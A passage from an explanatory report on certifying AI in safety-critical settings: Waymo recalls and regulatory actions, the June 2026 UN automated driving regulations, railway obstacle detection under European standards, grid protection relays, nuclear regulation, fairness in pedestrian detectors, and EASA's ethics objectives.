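A fleet can have a low crash rate and still make the same dangerous mistake repeatedly, since every car runs the same software. In 2025, Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. The company updated the software and recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said all its cars had the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

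In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's (2026) *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes it as the fleet's sixth recall, after others for flooded roads, gates and utility poles.

The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On one freeway near San Francisco, three Waymos entered an active construction closure. On another, a Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it starting on 11 November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways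 amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets.

Later that month Waymo issued two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One was for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had already corrected. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, explains that the company had no lasting remedy for the closed lanes, so it barred the cars from freeways.

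None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so none would appear in a table of crashes. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association has argued that people should judge driverless cars by consistent data over millions of miles, not by a viral video. He is right about average safety, but a construction worker behind a barrier has reason to care about eleven near misses in six weeks, even if the average is excellent. Regulators need information about both crashes and near misses, and NHTSA's crash reports cover only crashes.

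### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum where governments agree on vehicle rules adopted two closely related regulations on automated driving systems. They cover systems that do all of the driving, with or without a person in the driver's seat. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the regulations.

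A manufacturer has several duties under these rules:

- It runs a safety management system, with assigned responsibilities and procedures for the vehicle's whole life, and auditors check it.
- It writes a safety case showing that the automated system poses no unreasonable risk.
- It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that its simulations are credible.
- It monitors the vehicles in service, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authorities.
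- It fits a recorder that stores data about what the system did.

If a car relied on the person detector, an authority could examine the simulator, ask for a demonstration with a dummy or require more tests. The manufacturer would have to investigate and inform the authority if cars in service then failed to detect people more often than it had claimed in its safety case.

The regulations contain few numbers. According to Sidley, the draft text requires that the system detect relevant objects and that its driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News reports that automated driving must match or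 exceed that of a competent human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver in the crash studies, but the rules don't express it as a crash rate.

### Why there are so few thresholds

A fixed test would be simpler to apply. A regulation could require a car to brake for a dummy in 50 track scenarios, and any laboratory could repeat them. But manufacturers could train their cars for those scenarios, and passing all 50 would be little evidence about rare failures. A limit on deaths per mile would address what people care about, but nobody could check whether a car met it before the car went into service. A limit that suited a taxi in Phoenix might also be wrong for a lorry in Norway.

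The safety case avoids these problems because it lets manufacturers tailor their evidence to the vehicle, as UL 4600 does. If an authority thinks a manufacturer has overlooked something, it can ask about it without waiting for diplomats to amend the regulation. The approach also allowed countries with very different legal systems to agree, though the work still took about ten years.

The drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as unreasonable risk. Two authorities could disagree about the same safety case, and a manufacturer could apply to the one it expected to be more lenient. An expert assessor can recognize a weak argument, but authorities will need many such experts, and manufacturers know far more about their own systems. A rule that a car "shall not cause a collision" doesn't help much, since an assessor can tell after a crash that the car has broken it but can't confirm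 beforehand that it never will.

The drafting group has been preparing guidance on interpreting the rules, which could make the authorities' judgements more consistent. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology". It wants regulators to monitor the vehicles closely in service and revise the rules as evidence accumulates.

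Waymo's experience supports that caution. It already had a safety case, and its cars still drove into closed lanes after a recall for driving into construction sites. In-service reporting under the UN rules should alert an authority to such patterns even when nobody is hurt, but the authority then has to decide how many incidents are too many.

### Which countries have to follow them

The forum adopted two texts because its members belong to two treaties. The UN Regulation comes under a 1958 agreement on type approval, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan. Countries that apply a regulation under it accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the whole approval process in each country. National traffic law still determines where a car may drive itself. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, although the 1958 agreement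 normally gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

The second text is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. It has no direct legal force in those countries. Each government decides whether to adopt some or all of it into national law, and may set stricter rules. China's representative said her country was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

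American manufacturers will continue to certify their own vehicles. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations, which must be more specific and objective than a safety case. Companies that want to sell the same car in Europe may prepare the UN evidence anyway, and NHTSA could use that evidence as a model for what to ask of other manufacturers.

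## What holds back machine learning on railways, in power grids and in nuclear plants?

Lille opened a driverless metro line in 1983, and Paris, Nuremberg and dozens of other cities have since built their own. None of these lines required machine learning. Conventional software locates the trains and controls their speed, and because metros run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, engineers could mostly keep people off the tracks instead of programming trains to recognise them.

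Ordinary railway lines are open to walkers, falling trees and cars stuck on level crossings, so a driver has to watch for them. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that the train maker Siemens Mobility considers conventional automation inadequate for this job and knows of no product that can run trains fully automatically on open lines. Developers have therefore turned to cameras, laser scanners and neural networks.

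A train has to detect people from much further away than a car does, because steel wheels grip poorly on steel rails. If a regional train brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared, a tenth of the rate assumed earlier for a car, it needs about 580 metres to stop from 110 km/h. In the image from a camera with 50 pixels per degree, an adult is about 120 pixels tall at 40 metres but only about eight pixels tall at 600 metres.

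### How a railway accepts that a system is safe

In the European Union, a company that makes a significant change to a railway has to follow a legal procedure called the common safety method. The company must identify the hazards, show that it has controlled the risks and have an independent body check its work. It can justify a risk by following a recognised code of practice, comparing its system with a similar one that is already accepted, or estimating the risk explicitly.

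European standards provide most of the technical detail. EN 50126-1, *Railway applications* (2024), sets out a process for specifying and demonstrating reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over a system's whole life. The others cover the safety case and the software:

| Document | Subject | Position of a learned obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Common safety method | Legal procedure for judging risk | Applies as usual |
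| EN 50126 | Life cycle of a railway system | Applies as usual |
| EN 50129 | Safety case for electronic signalling systems | Applies, but its usual evidence is not enough |
| EN 50716 | Software development | AI and machine learning "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4 |

As with IEC 61508, developers can still use a technique with this grade if they justify the choice. But Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a report for the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, notes that developers using machine learning would also fail to meet many of EN 50716's other requirements for specific activities and documents.

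This mostly rules out the first way of justifying a risk, because the recognised code of practice for software advises against the technology. A developer can still compare its detector with a human driver or estimate the risk explicitly, but must then work out for itself what evidence would be convincing.

### An amendment without new requirements

CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, published the railway standard EN 50716 in 2023. In April 2026 it sent a draft amendment on AI, *Railway Applications*, to its national members for comment by 26 June. A standards catalogue lists publication for April 2027. The amendment adds guidance and clarifications but no new technical requirements.

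The amendment's main practical benefit is for software tools. The table that marks AI as "not recommended" is meant for the architecture of software that runs on the railway, and the amendment makes clear that the table does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code. A signalling company could therefore use a language model to draft test cases without going against the table, although it would still have to meet the standard's requirements for tools. The guidance also advises companies to record the versions of cloud-based models and to consider keeping local copies, in case the supplier changes or discontinues them.

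CENELEC's draft lists four familiar problems with learned components in the train: incomplete training data, unknown test coverage, uncertainty about whether the neural network has learned the right function, and small changes to the input that cause errors. CENELEC is not yet confident that existing techniques, or those under development, can solve these problems.

The committee argues that standards for AI in safety-critical fields are still too immature to build into EN 50716, and that guidance without new requirements leaves developers free to experiment. This is reasonable, because requiring developers to solve a problem that nobody can solve would not help an assessor. But the coming amendment will still mark the technology behind a company's promising obstacle detector as "not recommended", and will give the company no new criteria to meet.

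### The safe.trAIn project's 1% target

The most thorough public attempt to build a safety case for such a detector is safe.trAIn, a German project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led a group of 16 organisations, including research institutes, standards bodies and the three large TÜV testing companies. Their example was a regional train with no staff on board. It had to detect people on the track for their own safety, and large obstacles such as cars, rocks and fallen trees for the safety of its passengers.

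In *safe.trAIn*, a keynote talk from Siemens, Zeller (2025) explained that the project aimed for a system "overall as good as" a driver. The common safety method allows a new system to be compared with an accepted one in this way. Regional trains meet dangerous obstacles less than once a year, so the engineers chose the low-demand measure, the probability of failing when an obstacle appears. They set the limit at 1% using event trees, which trace each possible sequence of events from an obstacle to an accident or a safe stop. Meller and colleagues equate this with SIL 2, and 1% is the least strict limit for that level.

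They then translated the limit into recall, a standard machine-learning measure of the share of real obstacles that a detector finds. A 1% probability of failure means a recall of 99%, so in a test of 400 scenarios with a person on the track, the system may miss four. Zeller wanted to measure recall over scenarios so that many images of the same person would not count as separate successes. Recall does not count false alarms, so a detector with perfect recall could still make a train brake too often to keep to its timetable.

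A target failure rate of 1% looks modest beside aviation's one in a billion, and about 300 encounters without a failure would demonstrate it with 95% confidence. But if each train meets one dangerous obstacle a year, a fleet of 100 trains would take three years to meet 300. Developers can place dummies on a test track instead, although 300 runs towards the same dummy in the same place give little evidence of how the system would handle a landslide in fog.

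Comparing the system with a driver is also open to dispute. Earlier researchers measured how quickly and reliably people spot obstacles in a simulator, which gives developers a benchmark. But a machine and a person can have the same overall miss rate and still miss different obstacles. If the machine overlooks a fallen tree that any driver would have noticed, passengers are unlikely to be satisfied that its miss rate is no worse than a driver's.

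### Twenty-two things that could go wrong

The project's safety case rested on five "pillars": a controlled development process, redundant sensors and detectors, some understanding of why the system gives its answers, testing, and monitoring in operation. Strength in one was meant to partly compensate for weakness in another.

To organise the evidence about the neural networks, the team used a method that Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues described in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). They listed 22 ways in which machine learning might make the system unsafe, such as inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data and poor robustness. For each concern they worked through four steps, shown here for labels with an invented threshold:

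1. They identify the concern: some boxes drawn around people in the training images may be wrong.
2. They divide it into goals for this train, such as accurate labels for distant people.
3. They write a requirement that someone can check, for example that a second reviewer disagrees with no more than one box in 200.
4. They choose measures and collect evidence, in this case from manual inspections and automated checks.

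The third step is the hardest because nobody knows exactly how much one wrong label in 200 raises the chance of hitting someone. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, therefore recommend that railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists set the thresholds together. They also say that the list of concerns may be incomplete.

One test shows why the engineers wanted more than a good score. They checked whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle" and "human on rail" as part of its category "obstacle". It had learned both, but their scores were identical, which Zeller took as a sign that the network was relying on something the images had in common. If that was the surrounding track, for instance, the network might be less reliable when an obstacle hid the rails.

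### What the assessors found

TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the obstacle detector fell short of the required range of 600 metres and that the evidence was less mature than for conventional software. Röhrig also judged its detection performance inadequate and found the safety case unconvincing in many respects. The project had not adequately justified its acceptance thresholds or shown that its tests were representative. Its heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influence a network, depended heavily on subjective interpretation.

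The system was designed to combine learned and conventional detectors with cameras and lidar. In principle, this could prevent one mistake from making every channel fail, but Röhrig says the project did not implement such separate channels, and it was unclear whether combining the components improved overall performance. The project also did not examine whether developers could trust the tools that trained the networks. An error in such a tool can change the finished product and is harder to find than a compiler error, because nobody has written down what the trained network should look like.

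Zeller and Schnitzer list four concerns that the project could not show it had resolved:

| Concern | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images may differ from real ones | They knew of no publication that demonstrates a sufficient solution |
| The network may fail in rare situations | Developers need ways to find these situations and to detect unfamiliar scenes reliably |
| The network's outputs are uncertain | The project did not address this |
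| Conditions may change after the train enters service | Monitoring methods exist, but the project had not applied them |

They dismissed a related concern, that the meaning of "obstacle" might change, because "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". But even if people themselves don't change, the things they wear, carry and leave on level crossings will change over 30 years, so the fourth concern in the table still matters.

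The assessors also found that tests sometimes reveal a dangerous mistake that developers can't correct without causing others. The technical safety report required by EN 50129 covers correct operation in section 2 and the effects of faults in section 3. The project added a "section 2½" for behaviour that is neither correct nor caused by something breaking. An assessor can then see the problem, but still has to decide whether to accept it.

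Meller and colleagues are more positive and stress that the TÜV companies found the basic approach plausible. Röhrig agrees that the method is promising if developers apply it more thoroughly. Much work is left after three years, even with Siemens, three assessors and two standards bodies taking part. But the project was never meant to produce a finished train or a complete safety case, so its failure to do so doesn't show that a better-funded team would also fail.

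The project produced two short specifications. One defines terms for AI on railways, and the other sets out how to describe an operational design domain. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, says the second should give companies and test centres a reliable basis for defining the limits of an AI application. *Safe.trAIn*, a DIN report by Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), presents both documents as a foundation for later standards.

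### Driverless trains without learned detection

Some engineers are avoiding the problem by automating easier journeys. AutomatedTrain, another German project, aims to move empty trains between stations and sidings without staff. Siemens Mobility is a partner in this project too, but the obstacle detection uses no AI. The project has reused some of safe.trAIn's work on operating conditions. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the rail industry's digitalisation programme, planned to present the results at the InnoTrans trade fair in 2026.

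Low speed makes this more feasible. At 25 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared stops in about 30 metres, within easy range of a laser scanner. The train can stop for any large object the scanner detects between the rails. If the train is empty, a sudden stop can't injure passengers, though the train can still hit a worker.

A third project, ARTE, tested an upgrade for existing regional trains on lines without the modern European train control system. *Hochautomatisierte Zugsteuerung für Bahnstrecken ohne ETCS* (2025) describes automatic recognition of signals and obstacles, as well as remote control. Meller and colleagues note that its safety functions rely mainly on deterministic technology, which always responds predictably to the same input. Both projects can make rail services more flexible, but neither provides much evidence that a neural network can replace a driver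 at full speed.

### Power grids: advice is easier than protection

Grid companies already use machine learning where there is time to notice mistakes. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes more accurate forecasts and systems that give operators recommendations in real time. A bad forecast can be expensive, but grids have reserve power stations for when demand exceeds the forecast. If demand is 70,000 megawatts and the forecast was 2% too low, operators need another 1,400 megawatts from those reserves.

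Operators have good reason to want such help, because they face growing amounts of data and new operating conditions. In 2022, CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, set up a working group to study how machine learning could help with these problems and how mature the technology was. PJM (2024), which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, concluded from its own experiments that AI has enormous potential but would take time to fulfil it.

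In power-line protection, nobody has time to check a machine-learning model's recommendation. A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, usually within a fraction of a second. If it fails to act, a fallen line may electrocute someone or start a fire. If it opens the breaker when there is no fault, it can cut off a hospital or push electricity onto other lines that are already close to their limits.

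Most faults cause a large surge of current, which a relay can detect with a fixed limit. But a power line that has fallen on dry ground may draw no more current than a few households. Engineers call this a high-impedance fault, and no single limit reliably separates it from normal use. A neural network might learn to recognize its irregular pattern. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report from a committee of relay specialists, lists this use under "emerging applications", along with early detection of voltage instability.

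The relay must also almost never disconnect a healthy line. Suppose a neural network examines the current 60 times a second, or about 1.9 billion times a year. If each decision had a one in 100 million chance of a false alarm, the relay would disconnect the line wrongly about 19 times a year. Requiring several detections in a row may not help much, because an arc welder that looks like a fault in one measurement will probably look like one in the next.

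Wrong decisions can also spread. In August 2003, conventional relays that misidentified heavy loads as faults contributed to a blackout affecting about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. If many substations used copies of the same neural network, an unfamiliar pattern of electricity flow could cause errors in all of them at once. Automatic controls that adjust power stations every few seconds carry a similar risk, because their actions change the conditions to which other equipment responds.

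North American rules can also be harder to meet with a relay that uses a neural network. When a relay on the main transmission grid operates wrongly, standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require its owner to look for the cause and plan a correction. In a conventional relay, the cause might be a wrong setting that an engineer can change in minutes. If the relay uses a neural network, the owner may know which event it got wrong but not why, and retraining may cause new mistakes.

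### Nuclear plants: an old caution about software

Nuclear regulators were wary of complex software long before neural networks became common. Britain's Sizewell B plant, which opened in 1995, uses computers to shut down the reactor in an emergency. After years of argument about how reliable the program was, the plant's safety case relied on a fairly modest reliability claim for the computers and on a second protection system without software. A neural network would be much harder to assess, since assessors at Sizewell could at least read the code.

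In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers principles instead of binding rules, and bases the level of caution needed on how bad the consequences of a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A program that suggests when to inspect a pump needs less scrutiny than one that decides whether to shut down a reactor. The regulators expect developers to use established safety engineering wherever it applies and to design the plant to tolerate the AI's mistakes.

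The IEC has published a Technical Report, IEC TR 63468, on AI in nuclear instrumentation and control. As on the railways, a supplier can find advice and examples but no agreed test to pass.

Nuclear plants therefore start with tasks outside the safety systems. American operators use machine learning to sort the thousands of problem reports their staff write. At Diablo Canyon in California, a generative AI tool helps employees search the plant's technical documents. Such tools can still affect safety indirectly, for example if a search misses an important maintenance instruction. But a qualified person reads the results, and the reactor's protection system does not depend on these tools.

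### Few failures to learn from

These industries prevent accidents so well that they have little data about them. A large pipe break that rapidly drains the cooling water is one of the main accidents that emergency systems in nuclear plants are meant to handle, but no commercial reactor has ever had one. Developers can train a network on simulated breaks, but they have no real break to compare the simulation with. Railways and grid companies are somewhat better off because they can stage a collision with a dummy or drop a live wire onto a test field.

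Data can be scarce even in a research project. Delays in obtaining test data held up the safe.trAIn project. Its partners extended it by three months, and the assessors received the final safety case only near the end. Test runs on busy railway lines are difficult to arrange, so the team collected real images at a freight company's site in Berlin and added synthetic ones. Images from one site cannot represent every cutting, station and level crossing in Germany, and the project could not show that the synthetic images covered the rest.

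Sharing data between companies would help, particularly records of near misses. But a model also learns the peculiarities of the equipment that produced its data. A camera mounted higher on another train records people from a different angle, and a fault on a rural power line looks different from one on a city line.

### Thirty years of updates

Trains commonly stay in service for 30 years or more, and some American nuclear plants are licensed to run for 80. Few suppliers of AI chips or training software promise support for anywhere near that long. A railway that retrained its obstacle detector every year could need 30 versions over a single train's life, each with new safety evidence. Without retraining, the detector would still depend on images about 30 years old in the train's last years of service.

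To reduce the cost, the safe.trAIn team used software that repeated the relevant tests and updated the evidence in the safety case whenever developers changed a model or its data. This could save much clerical work and make it harder to forget a test. But experts still had to interpret some of the measurements, and Zeller and Schnitzer point out that a program cannot create evidence that depends on reviews. The independent assessor also has to decide whether the new evidence is good enough.

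Long projects also suffer when the rules change. UNIFE (2025), which represents Europe's rail suppliers, complained that new digital laws arriving during manufacturing or validation severely affect costs and delivery dates. It asked the European Commission to exempt older contracts from a cybersecurity law and a data law, and to simplify the AI Act. The suppliers have an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but their point about timing is fair. A company may have to show that it complies with rules that did not exist when it agreed on the design and set the price.

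### Security and the problem of updates

Operators of critical infrastructure often isolate the computers that control pumps, switches and signals from the internet. Machine learning makes that isolation harder to maintain, because developers want data from the equipment and a way to send back new models. Each connection is a possible route for an attacker. A compromised update could put the same faulty model into every substation that receives it.

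In December 2025, agencies from seven countries addressed these risks in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA is the American cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Besides attacks, CISA warns about models that drift over time and AI that leads people to bypass safety processes. For example, a model might have learned how a healthy pump sounds. After years of wear and two replacement bearings, the model's warnings may be wrong, and an operator who trusts it may skip the manual inspection that would have revealed the error.

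Security measures can slow updates. NERC's cybersecurity standards require owners of important grid control systems to keep a record of the installed software, authorise changes to it and check that the changes have not weakened security. These precautions are sensible, but they suit a program that changes once every few years better than a model that needs frequent retraining. A railway or power company therefore has safety reasons both to update a model quickly and to change it as rarely as possible.

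### Who can assess the evidence?

An assessor of conventional railway software can check much of the work against established rules. Both TÜV companies found that machine learning requires more judgement about each application. To assess the 600-metre obstacle detector, someone has to understand braking distances and railway operations, recognise a biased set of images, and know whether a statistical test supports the developers' claim. Few people have learned all of this, because engineers normally train in either safety or machine learning.

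A team can combine the skills, as safe.trAIn did, but each safety case needs several scarce specialists. Röhrig thinks the project's procedure cannot yet be easily transferred to other applications, so the next team will have to develop and defend much of its own argument. The companies that build the detectors are looking for the same specialists. Siemens Mobility lost so many staff during the project that it had to bring in outside experts to finish its share.

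One way to build up experience is to start with a system that only gives advice, as aviation has done with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. A railway could start with an obstacle detector that alerts the driver but never applies the brakes. Assessors would see real failures, developers would collect images from ordinary journeys, and the driver would remain responsible for stopping the train. However, a good record of alerts is only partial evidence for driverless operation, because nobody knows how often the driver would have noticed the obstacle anyway unless the company measures that as well.

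## Can ethical principles be turned into requirements that someone can certify?

Railway assessors may disagree about the evidence for an obstacle detector, but they agree that it should keep the train from hitting anyone. In policy, trustworthiness also includes aims such as fairness and human oversight, and people disagree about what these require. An assessor can check them only after someone has defined them more precisely.

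In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI made the best-known attempt to turn ethical principles into requirements. Its guidelines start from fundamental rights and set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. The group translated these into seven requirements, and in 2020 it published ALTAI, a list of questions that developers can use to assess their own systems. Neither the guidelines nor the list is binding. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that the preamble of the EU AI Act refers to the guidelines and encourages providers to voluntarily adopt further requirements based on them.

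The table applies the seven requirements to a car that brakes when its camera network detects a person. The examples are illustrative.

| Requirement | What an assessor could check | What somebody has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | How often the network misses people, including in fog | How much risk is tolerable |
| Privacy and data governance | Whether the car stores images of faces, and for how long | Little, because data protection law covers most of it |
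| Transparency | Whether the car's records let investigators reconstruct a crash | Who is owed an explanation, and how detailed |
| Accountability | Whether a named manager approved the network | Who should pay when nobody was careless |
| Human agency and oversight | Whether the driver can cancel the braking | Whether the driver should be able to |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Miss rates for different groups | Which groups to compare, and what gap is acceptable |
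| Societal and environmental well-being | How much electricity the computer uses | Which effects on society count, and how much |

Robustness is the easiest to assess, because engineers have established measures for it and can test against a limit once one is set. The last three rows are much harder. If drivers can cancel the braking, they can avoid a needless emergency stop in front of a lorry, but a panicking driver may also cancel it by pressing the wrong pedal. Tests can show how often each happens, but not how much of the driver's freedom to give up for the pedestrian's safety. Similarly, driverless taxis might prevent crashes but put taxi drivers out of work, and no measurement converts one effect into the other.

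Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, point out that ALTAI's glossary leaves room for interpretation. They expect developers to struggle with the AI Act as they did with Europe's data protection law, when many could not relate legal norms to technical choices. They propose a shared vocabulary that would link each function of a system, such as detecting objects, to the requirements it supports or undermines. They want developers to use this vocabulary for insight and not as a "stamp of approval".

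### When a detector misses children more often

Fairness in a person detector is at least partly measurable. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern compared how well detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in American driving images. The detectors did worse on darker-skinned people, and neither the time of day nor pedestrians being partly hidden explained the difference.

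In a larger test, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 images. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. A 2023 version of the paper also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between light-skinned and dark-skinned people, but the later version emphasizes age. These were research detectors working on single images, so the figures don't show how often a production car would hit anyone. Without comparable figures from carmakers, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap remains in cars on sale.

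Size probably explains some of the difference for children. The camera from the railway example shows an adult 40 metres away as about 120 pixels tall. At the same distance, a child of 1.1 metres would be only about 80 pixels tall, the same as an adult at 62 metres. But the car needs the same distance to stop for either of them, so the child's size does not make the misses any more acceptable.

Suppose a detector has to find 98% of pedestrians, and one pedestrian in 20 is a child. A detector that misses 1.5% of adults and 11.5% of children would pass, because it misses 2% of pedestrians overall.

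This is a safety problem if the hazard analysis allows at most 2% for any person in the car's path. Detecting adults well does not make children safer. An assessor could therefore reject the network for exceeding the limit for children, without deciding whether it discriminates against them. The same would apply if it exceeded the limit for darker-skinned people.

Suppose the developers then retrain the network, and the new version misses 0.5% of lighter-skinned pedestrians and 1.5% of darker-skinned ones. Both rates are within the limit, so the network meets the safety requirement, but it still misses darker-skinned pedestrians three times as often. Whether that difference is acceptable is a question of fairness, which the hazard analysis doesn't cover.

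Sometimes the two aims conflict. Here are two invented networks, each tested on 9,500 adults and 500 children:

| Network | Adults missed | Children missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 (1%) | 30 (6%) | 125 (1.25%) |
| B | 190 (2%) | 10 (2%) | 200 (2%) |

If the 2% limit applies to the average, both networks pass and A looks better. If it applies to each group, only B passes. Choosing B protects 20 more children but exposes 95 more adults. Test results can't establish whether that choice is right. Someone might defend it because children are less able to look out for themselves, or reject it because more people get hurt.

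Developers can often avoid the dilemma by adding a radar or by improving the network for everyone, for example by training it on more images of children. Li and colleagues found that in some driving conditions detectors were both fairer and more accurate, so greater fairness doesn't always reduce accuracy. But an assessor has to judge the network that the company submits.

Measuring fairness also takes more data. By the rule given earlier, about 150 encounters without a miss support the claim that a miss rate is below 2%. Supporting that claim for every combination of three age bands, two ranges of skin tone, wheelchair use or not, and day or night takes about 3,600 encounters, because there are 24 combinations. Someone also has to label the skin tone of people who never agreed to it, so measuring fairness conflicts with protecting privacy. The AI Act partly settles this conflict by letting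 providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

### EASA's eight ethics objectives

EASA has gone furthest of the regulators discussed so far in turning the seven requirements into things an applicant must do. Its 2024 concept paper contains eight ethics objectives (ET-01 to ET-08) alongside the technical ones. Under ET-01, the applicant carries out an ethics-based assessment of any system that uses machine learning. EASA considers robustness and transparency fully covered by its technical objectives, and human oversight mostly covered. Under ET-03, the applicant complies with data protection law and can confirm this with a record or an impact assessment.

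Slides by David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, outline how the agency revised these objectives in 2025 for its proposed rules. ET-01 remains as an assessment of the risks of using the system. The table lists the main changes to the others, as far as the slides show them.

| Objective | 2024 concept paper | 2025 rulemaking |
|---|---|---|
| ET-02 | The system creates no risk of overreliance, emotional attachment, addiction or manipulation | Applies from Level 2, and overreliance moves to human factors |
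| ET-04 | Developers avoid unfair bias as far as it could harm performance and safety | Developers avoid unfair bias, without that qualification |
| ET-05 | Users know they are dealing with AI and what data it records about them | Moves to explainability |
| ET-06 | Developers analyse the system's effects on the environment and health | Narrows to effects specific to AI |
| ET-07 and ET-08 | Users learn the new skills they need and keep the old ones | Move to human factors |

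The moves to human factors make sense because an assessor can check for overreliance and test skills without a theory of human autonomy. EASA's concept paper suggests checking for overreliance by testing whether users can still oversee the system. In the taxiing example, an assessor could put pilots in a simulator, make the display omit a mechanic and count how many pilots notice. EASA also suggests evaluating skills at the end of training.

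ET-04, on unfair bias, is harder to verify. The objective describes a result, but the suggested way to comply is to make everyone involved in development aware of unfair bias, for example through a policy, procedures or guidance. A supplier could run a training course, record who attended and still deliver a network that misses darker-skinned ground staff more often than lighter-skinned staff. An assessor would be more likely to detect this through the technical objectives on data and performance, if the supplier had broken down the results by skin tone.

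The new wording of ET-04, which Waller gives in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, is broader than the old one because it covers unfair bias that does not harm safety. It is also closer to the AI Act, whose article on data covers biases that affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. The new wording would probably cover a system that gave the best shifts to younger cabin crew, which the old wording might not have covered. But an assessor at an aviation safety agency would then have to decide what counts as a fair roster.

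Another proposed requirement is that a Level 2 system and its planned use must not have "socially unacceptable characteristics". To test for that, an assessor would probably have to decide whose opinion counts. Waller mentions a separate objective on whether a system's planned use is acceptable, which may partly answer that question.

EASA's concept paper also leaves some questions about accountability, and the assessment of effects on jobs and democracy, to other European or national authorities. This division keeps safety engineers from ruling on employment policy. It also means that no single certificate would cover all seven requirements.

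EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference of aviation authorities describes AI assurance as "evidence" that a system performs its function safely. Under ethics and societal acceptance, the paper lists "consideration" of fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence. Applicants can show that they have considered fairness with the minutes of a meeting where they discussed it, without showing that the system is fair.

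### What aviation professionals accept

EASA also asked people in the industry what they would find acceptable. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports on 231 aviation professionals who rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7 for each of eight hypothetical scenarios. In one, AI monitors a pilot's physiological data to judge workload. In another, it starts a go-around, which means breaking off a landing and climbing away.

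The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. EASA (2025) called this figure "acceptance" in its press release, but it combines comfort (4.58), acceptance (4.34) and trust (4.28). Of the 231 respondents, 171, or 74%, rejected at least one scenario by rating their acceptance at 3 or lower. They agreed much more about regulation, with 80% to 98% wanting rules in the six scenarios where the survey asked about it.

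Respondents gave the lowest score to a scenario in which AI takes over from air traffic controllers, who then lose the skills to step in if it fails. They gave the highest, 4.88, to AI that assigns airlines to airport terminals, although that scenario described potentially biased results. Berlenga observes that this case has no direct link to safety. The scores therefore measure how comfortable professionals are with a use of AI, which can differ from whether it meets a principle of fairness.

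The sample also limits what the survey can show. EASA invited its own AI community and advertised the survey online, so respondents chose to take part. About 81% were men, and 76% worked directly with AI. The survey closed in January 2024, more than a year and a half before EASA published the results. It did not survey passengers as a group, but EASA plans a second survey of the general public. A score of 4.4 is not useful as a pass mark, though the answers can still help regulators identify possible problems, such as the loss of manual skills.

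### Can anyone certify a principle?

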